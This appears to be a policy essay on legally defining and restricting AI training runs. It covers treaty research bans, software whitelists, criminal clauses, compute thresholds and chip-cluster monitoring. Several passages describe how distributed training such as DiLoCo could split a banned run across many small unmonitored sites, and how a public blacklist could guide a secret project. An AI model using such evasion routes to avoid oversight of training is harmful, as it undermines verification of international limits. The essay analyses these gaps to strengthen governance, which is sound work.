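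The draft's list of methods includes optimizers, so whether Muon is restricted depends on how much computation it saves. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed only about 52% of the operations that AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, needed to reach the same result. That year Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned both kinds of optimizer more carefully and found that Muon and similar methods were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Muon's savings are plausibly a dramatic reduction by Moonshot's measurement, but modest by Stanford's.

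Muon is meant for neural networks, including small image classifiers that the drafters don't want to restrict. Its central calculation, the Newton–Schulz iteration, is older and more general. CP2K, a program for simulating molecules and materials, uses it to find how electrons are distributed among large numbers of atoms. A chemist who found a faster version of the iteration could improve Muon without having trained a neural network.

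DeepGEMM, which DeepSeek released in 2025, multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers. Like FlashAttention, it shortens running time without reducing the number of operations. The draft's list of methods mentions neither kernels nor number formats, though "other training methods" might include them. The library speeds up both training and the use of finished models. The treaty allows the use of finished models, but Article VIII has no rule for software that serves both purposes. DeepSeek wrote DeepGEMM for its own models, but low-precision multiplication also has uses in physics. In 2023 Ootomo and colleagues used the Ozaki scheme with 8-bit integers to make a simulation of quantum circuits run up to 4.33 times as fast.

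Enzyme is a compiler tool for automatic differentiation that Moses and Churavy presented in 2020. It takes a program in a language such as C++ or Julia and produces a second program that computes the first program's derivatives. Its developers have applied it to simulations of shock waves and neutrons in nuclear reactors. It probably falls outside Article VIII, since existing frameworks already differentiate language models efficiently. But its first paper presented it as a tool for machine learning, and programmers have since connected it to JAX. The exemption for specific applications would not cover it if a later version noticeably sped up the training of language models.

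DiLoCo, a training method from Google DeepMind, is the clearest case for restriction. In ordinary training across many chips, the chips exchange derivatives after every step. For a model with 7 billion weights, one copy of these derivatives is 14 gigabytes, which takes almost two minutes to send at one gigabit per second. In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains alone for about 500 steps before the groups combine their changes, so the average delay falls to about a quarter of a second per step. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion weights across three continents.

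DiLoCo threatens the treaty's monitoring. If they lost no speed, a hundred clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, while one cluster would need two years. This would be illegal, because the treaty treats chips "networked to perform workloads together" as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to find a hundred small sites. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) also describes slow connections between groups of chips as a possible way to permit the use of models while preventing large training runs, but methods like DiLoCo weaken that safeguard.

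*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training across several clusters from training on computers contributed by volunteers. Article VIII would probably restrict a company's research on DiLoCo even if the company used it only to link two monitored data centres, because the same method works at unmonitored sites.

| Software | Under Article VIII's text | Under the drafters' broader notes | Use outside AI |
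|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Unclear: operations or chip time? | Restricted | None established |
| Muon | Unclear: how large is the saving? | Restricted | Its central calculation, in chemistry |
| DeepGEMM | Unclear: also speeds up permitted use | Restricted | The same kind of arithmetic, in physics |
| Enzyme | Probably free | Free unless it speeds up AI training | Simulations of shock waves and reactors |
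| DiLoCo | Restricted | Restricted | None established |

Even for DiLoCo, the text leaves open whether the research would be controlled or banned.

### Damage outside AI

Scher and colleagues hope that the research restriction will do negligible damage outside AI, and the five cases test that hope. FlashAttention and DiLoCo support it, because almost nobody outside AI would miss an improved version of either. Enzyme also supports it, as long as officials do not restrict general compilers.

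The other two cases are less reassuring, because under the broader standard a numerical analyst who sped up the Newton–Schulz iteration or 8-bit multiplication would be doing restricted research, whatever its purpose. The draft requires governments to set up secure channels for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries", so the analyst might have to keep a result about matrices secret. Scientists would keep their existing software but lose future improvements. Relatively few people do such work, however, and the narrower standard would not apply to most of them.

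The two clauses on chips would do more harm to computational science than the software restrictions, whose effect could be small. The draft counts GPUs as AI chips, and supercomputers such as Frontier and El Capitan get most of their speed from GPUs or similar processors. If nobody may design more efficient AI chips, cosmologists and weather forecasters also stop getting faster machines, so the harm could not be negligible.

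### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

The draft's second instrument is the AI Technique Whitelist, which lists the methods permitted in monitored runs. It does not apply to smaller runs, so only developers of large runs face uncertainty about what is permitted, and they can resolve it before spending much money. The technical body maintains the list, subject to an American or Chinese veto. It can also approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run.

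Under this rule, Muon's creators could publish it and a chemist could borrow from it. A company would only have to wait for approval before using it in a monitored run. The drafter still has to choose how specific the list's entries should be. An entry for "gradient-based optimizers" would allow Muon at once, while an entry for "Adam" would exclude it and perhaps also a slightly altered Adam. The draft treaty contains no initial list.

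A whitelist cannot prevent discoveries, because researchers can make them in small runs. Jordan and colleagues developed Muon largely on the smallest GPT-2, in runs of less than 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the size that needs approval. But the Stanford tests of Muon show that a gain at small scale may shrink in larger models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The whitelist would slow progress by keeping researchers from testing new methods at large scale, without censoring anyone. It would not hinder a secret project, which could use any published method.

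Governments would have to restrict publication to keep new methods from a secret project. If they blacklist papers or code, anything unlisted is allowed, so a dangerous method puts the public at risk until officials notice it. By then others may have copied it. A secret developer could also learn from a public blacklist which methods work.

Article VIII avoids some of this delay by describing the forbidden research in general terms, but this shifts the uncertainty to researchers. They must judge before publishing whether their saving is "dramatic", and each country would penalize those who do restricted research unlawfully. They can ask the technical body for a ruling, but the body's head has a thirty-day emergency power over the FLOP limits that also covers the boundaries of restricted research.

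American law offers two other ways to divide the burden. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists unless officials release it. This is effectively a whitelist for publications, and physicists have to judge whether the law covers their work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials order secrecy for particular patent applications, so the inventor knows what is forbidden. Similar orders for individual AI methods would give researchers clear notice, but only if they submitted their work before posting it.

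Either approach might violate freedom of speech. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before a higher court could rule. Scher thinks it is still unclear whether such bans are constitutional.

Scher also calls verification of the research ban one of the treaty's weak points. He estimates that the technical staff of the leading AI companies total one or two thousand people, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. These methods help only while people do the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI may take over work on algorithms relatively early, and systems such as CUDA Agent already write kernels. If AI did the research, inspectors would have to find out what people were using existing models for,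 which Scher expects to be much harder.

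## Combining the definitions into one legal clause

A limit on the size of training runs came closer to the intended results than the other definitions. To turn it into a criminal statute, the drafter still has to decide what happens to finished models, whether to mention software, what a defendant must have known, who has to prove it, who may grant exceptions and who may change the numbers. Congress may face these choices soon, because Sanders plans to revive his bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

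### Training runs and finished models

The main trigger could be a number of operations, either alone or combined with a dangerous ability. Adding the ability would spare large but harmless models. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties discourages developers from looking for them. A company that never tests whether its model can design a pathogen has nothing to report. The threat of prison would discourage testing even more, so the lack of a dangerous ability fits better as a ground for an exception, which would give developers a reason to test.

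Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask how to count wasted work. Large runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved copy, and some experimental techniques bring no improvement. The simplest rule is to count every operation the chips perform, so officials don't have to judge which ones helped the model. Developers would then have to leave a margin for waste. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a developer who expects to repeat 5% of the work after crashes could plan for at most 9.5 × 10²³.

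Under the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system during the pause if its training had taken 10²⁵ or more operations, according to The Standard. This covers finished models, so the hospital could fine-tune gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, but not Llama 3.1 405B, even on one letter. The rule would not require a running total of later training, and it would stop small changes with large effects, though only in the biggest models. Tom's Guide reports that the new department could also order that dangerous systems be disconnected from the internet or made inoperative. Such an order would work on a company's own servers but not on weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

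A drafter could instead define prohibited models by their origin, much as the law does with stolen goods. Nobody could distribute or run a model they knew came from an illegal training run. Older models would stay legal whatever their size. Violations would be hard to prove, since someone who receives a renamed file may not know where it came from.

### Software and general numerical tools

A clause about training runs doesn't have to name any software, but an express exclusion for general numerical libraries is worth including. US law punishes people who intentionally help others commit a crime, so without the exclusion, the maintainers of a popular library might fear prosecution even if they would probably win.

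An exclusion for "general numerical tools" would bring back the problem of defining software, because a court would have to decide whether a kernel such as FlashAttention is general. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act avoids this. Companies that supply components for high-risk AI systems must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical help it needs. This duty does not apply to those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

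That test is easy to apply, but it would exempt Megatron-LM, which is open source, and not cuBLAS, which is the more general tool. cuBLAS is free to use, but Nvidia does not publish its source code. A better exclusion would cover activities, so that writing, publishing, teaching and improving software would be lawful under any licence. The only exception would be supplying software to someone while knowing that they will use it in a particular illegal run. A government that also wanted to restrict research on methods such as DiLoCo would need a separate law.

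The weather analysis needs its own exclusion. Defining training as adjusting "values that a system keeps and uses to process new inputs" may not exclude it, because each analysis starts from a forecast based on the previous one. A prosecutor could argue that a single system has been adjusting itself for years. At 10²⁰ operations per analysis and four analyses a day, the running total would pass 10²⁴ operations in just under seven years.

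Requiring the system to keep its values unchanged would solve this, but it would also exempt any future AI that learns continuously during use, a possibility that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise. It is safer to state that estimating the condition of a physical system from measurements is not training. A developer could not easily pass off the weights of GraphCast or a language model as such an estimate, because the weights do not refer to places and times as the numbers in a weather analysis do.

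### What the defendant knew and who must prove it

The strictest option would criminalize exceeding the limit, even by accident. US courts resist this for serious crimes. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that to convict a man of possessing an unregistered machine gun, prosecutors had to prove he knew his rifle could fire automatically. By analogy, prosecutors would have to prove that a developer knew the facts that made a run too large, but not that the developer knew the law.

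Requiring full knowledge would reward a company that avoided adding up the work of its separate teams. The Sanders–Casar bill requires only recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. That standard suits people who carry out training runs, because anyone who controls thousands of chips can count the computation those chips do. But a student who downloads a merged model can't reconstruct its history from the file, and every download of unknown origin carries some risk. The law should therefore require knowledge for people who receive models or supply tools.

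Presumptions are another way to deal with intent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues presumes that unauthorized development in breach of its limits is aimed at superintelligence, and the developer cannot rebut the presumption. The limits arguably include the approval requirement that starts at 10²² FLOP. This could be harsh on a university that trained a protein model with 10²³ FLOP and forgot to ask for approval, because it might then be convicted of pursuing superintelligence.

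The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no such risk. The Commission then decides. The company that knows the model best is therefore responsible for explaining it. A US criminal statute could not safely copy either presumption, but an agency could use the EU's when considering a request for an exception.

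The drafter must also decide who has to prove whether a developer had permission. The same question arises in US drug law, because doctors may prescribe opioids that others may not supply. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of authorization, prosecutors must prove that he knew he was acting outside it, or intended to. The clause could adopt a similar rule, so that once a developer produced a permit, prosecutors would have to prove that the developer knowingly went beyond it.

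### Exceptions, rulings and changes to the numbers

The draft treaty allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and anything else that the head of its technical body considers safe. An exception can also create a presumption of approval for smaller monitored runs, which would help GraphCast if its training took more than 10²² FLOP. A company could exploit a list of exempt fields by presenting a general chatbot as a medical assistant. The EU guidelines instead use the range of tasks a model performs, which is harder to misrepresent.

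Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could veto an exception. This protects each country from dangerous exceptions, but it also lets each block the other's products.

Advance rulings would help developers close to the limit, particularly those whose estimates fall just under it, since the true count could be higher. US export rules give officials 14 days to classify a product and 30 days to answer broader questions about what the rules mean. A ruling on a training run should be simpler than many of these decisions, because the developer would submit the number of weights, the amount of data and the planned chips.

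The numbers must be able to change as training methods improve. The Standard reports that the House bill would have the secretary of the new department adjust its threshold every year. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments each have three months to object. Under the draft treaty, an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China accept it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have a 15-seat council decide by majority if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours.

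Bullock and colleagues (2024) warn in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that US agencies face legal obstacles to updating definitions quickly. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and under the major questions doctrine they expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic or political importance. A statute should therefore state that the agency may change the number, and by how much.

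Drug law again offers a precedent for emergencies. The Attorney General can temporarily ban a new drug that poses an imminent hazard, after 30 days' notice, and the Supreme Court upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). An immediate cut in a training limit would come without that notice, and the Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were lawful when they committed them. The agency could instead order training runs to pause, and only those who ignored the order would commit a crime.

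### An illustrative clause

The following text is an illustration and does not come from any bill or treaty. It uses the draft treaty's numbers.

> **Illustration**
>
> (1) A person commits an offence by training a model past the limit without a permit, if the person knows that the training will pass the limit or recklessly disregards that risk.
>
> (2) The limit is 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for a model that existed before this law.
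>
> (3) "Training" means adjusting values that a system keeps and uses to process new inputs. Estimating the condition of a physical system from measurements is not training.
>
> (4) The count starts when this law takes effect. It includes every integer or floating-point operation used to train the model, to train any model whose weights it started from, or to generate training data that the developer made or bought.
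>
> (5) A person commits an offence by distributing or running a model knowing that its training breached (1), or by supplying software or chips for a particular training run knowing that the run will breach (1).
>
> (6) Writing, publishing, teaching or improving software is otherwise lawful under this section.
>
> (7) The agency must grant a permit if the applicant shows that the model will perform only a narrow range of tasks and poses no serious danger.
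>
> (8) The agency must rule within 30 days on whether a planned run needs a permit. A person who keeps to the plan may rely on the ruling.
>
> (9) The agency may raise or lower each limit in (2) by up to a factor of ten, with 90 days' notice. In an emergency it may order runs to pause for up to 30 days, and knowingly disobeying the order is an offence.

The table treats each program as if someone ran it after the law took effect.

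| | Program | Intended result | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weather analysis | Spare | Spares | The exclusion in (3), and size |
| 2 | PyMC, eight schools | Spare | Spares | Size |
| 3 | Cosmology on Frontier | Spare | Spares | It processes no new inputs |
| 4 | GraphCast | Spare, but larger relatives are in dispute | Spares; ESM3 probably needs a permit | Size |
| 5 | llm.c | Spare | Spares | Size, and (6) for the published code |
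| 6 | Megatron-LM | In dispute | Spares the library, but not everyone who adapts it | Knowledge of a particular run |
| 7 | Llama 3.1 405B | Catch | Catches | 38 times the limit |
| 8 | Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120B | In dispute | Spares | Size |

How the clause applies to ESM3 is uncertain for two reasons. ESM3's published total is barely above the limit, so a similar run could fall on either side, and the developer would need a ruling. If ESM3 required a permit, officials would have to decide whether a model that designs proteins "poses no serious danger". That phrase is too vague to define a crime, but it is more acceptable as a condition for a permit, because an applicant who misjudges it loses time and money but does not go to prison.

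With Megatron-LM, the hard case is an Nvidia support engineer who fixes a fault for a customer with 20,000 chips. The engineer may suspect that the customer's run is illegal, but paragraph (5) requires knowledge. Lowering the standard to recklessness would make a conviction easier, but volunteers who maintain open-source code might then feel obliged to investigate everyone who reported a bug.

The hospital's job is clearly lawful, but so is a small fine-tuning job that removes a model's safety training. A limit low enough to prohibit that fine-tuning would also prohibit the hospital's job and most students' work. A legislator worried about misuse would need a separate offence based on what the modified model is for.

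### Limits on chips or companies

A law can avoid defining software by regulating the chips that run it or the companies that pay for it. The table shows a limit of 16 H100s from the draft treaty and a spending threshold of $1 billion a year from Ball and Ramakrishnan.

| | Program | Intended result | Chip clusters above 16 H100s | Companies spending over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weather analysis | Spare | Monitors | Spares |
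| 2 | PyMC, eight schools | Spare | Spares on a laptop | Spares |
| 3 | Cosmology on Frontier | Spare | Monitors | Spares |
| 4 | GraphCast | Spare, but larger relatives are in dispute | Monitors in a large data centre | Covers Google; ESM3's developer probably not |
| 5 | llm.c | Spare | Spares on one machine | Spares |
| 6 | Megatron-LM | In dispute | Spares; has no chips | Unclear for Nvidia |
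| 7 | Llama 3.1 405B | Catch | Monitors | Covers Meta |
| 8 | Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120B | In dispute | Spares on a few chips | Spares |

Under the draft treaty, any cluster faster than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule affects few individuals. Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, work together, or exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits a second. Private owners could keep their chips, though some might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

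Because no bright line separates AI chips from others, the limit depends on total speed, adjusted for the number of bits. If the European weather centre's computer performs 3 × 10¹⁶ 64-bit operations a second, it is equivalent to

(3 × 10¹⁶ × 64) ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 16) ≈ 120 H100s.

The centre would therefore be monitored, although its computer relies on general-purpose processors. By contrast, the 32 chips that trained GraphCast are equivalent to only nine H100s. They would be monitored in a data centre full of other chips, but not in a building of their own.

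Monitoring is much milder than prohibition and would let the forecasters continue their work. But inspectors who visit the centre still need to know which computations are illegal, so the chip rule depends on a definition of a training run. The rule also misses small jobs like the hospital's, and developers who secretly spread a large run over many small sites. Scher and colleagues say governments may have to lower the limit to eight H100s, which would put Karpathy's eight-chip machine exactly at the limit.

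Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies because, they argue, the firms at the frontier change more slowly than their models. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and programming. It would almost certainly have fallen below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, but a rule based on spending would still have applied to OpenAI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models that perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" and show reasoning comparable to human thought. The text avoids defining software, but it still includes a test of the research's purpose and a description of the models' abilities. A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing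 its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

They designed the approach for duties that could range from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants, and they do not propose a ban. A ban on all training by covered companies would stop Google from building another GraphCast, and a ban limited to general models would still miss smaller developers. At 40% of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations on H100s costs about $1.4 million, roughly 1/700 of the spending threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of chip time for DeepSeek-V3 at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

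Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread beyond the leading companies, and they say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. A spending threshold could still support a ban on large runs by adding duties for the biggest companies. For example, it could require them to protect their unpublished training methods from theft, which a limit on operations can't prevent.
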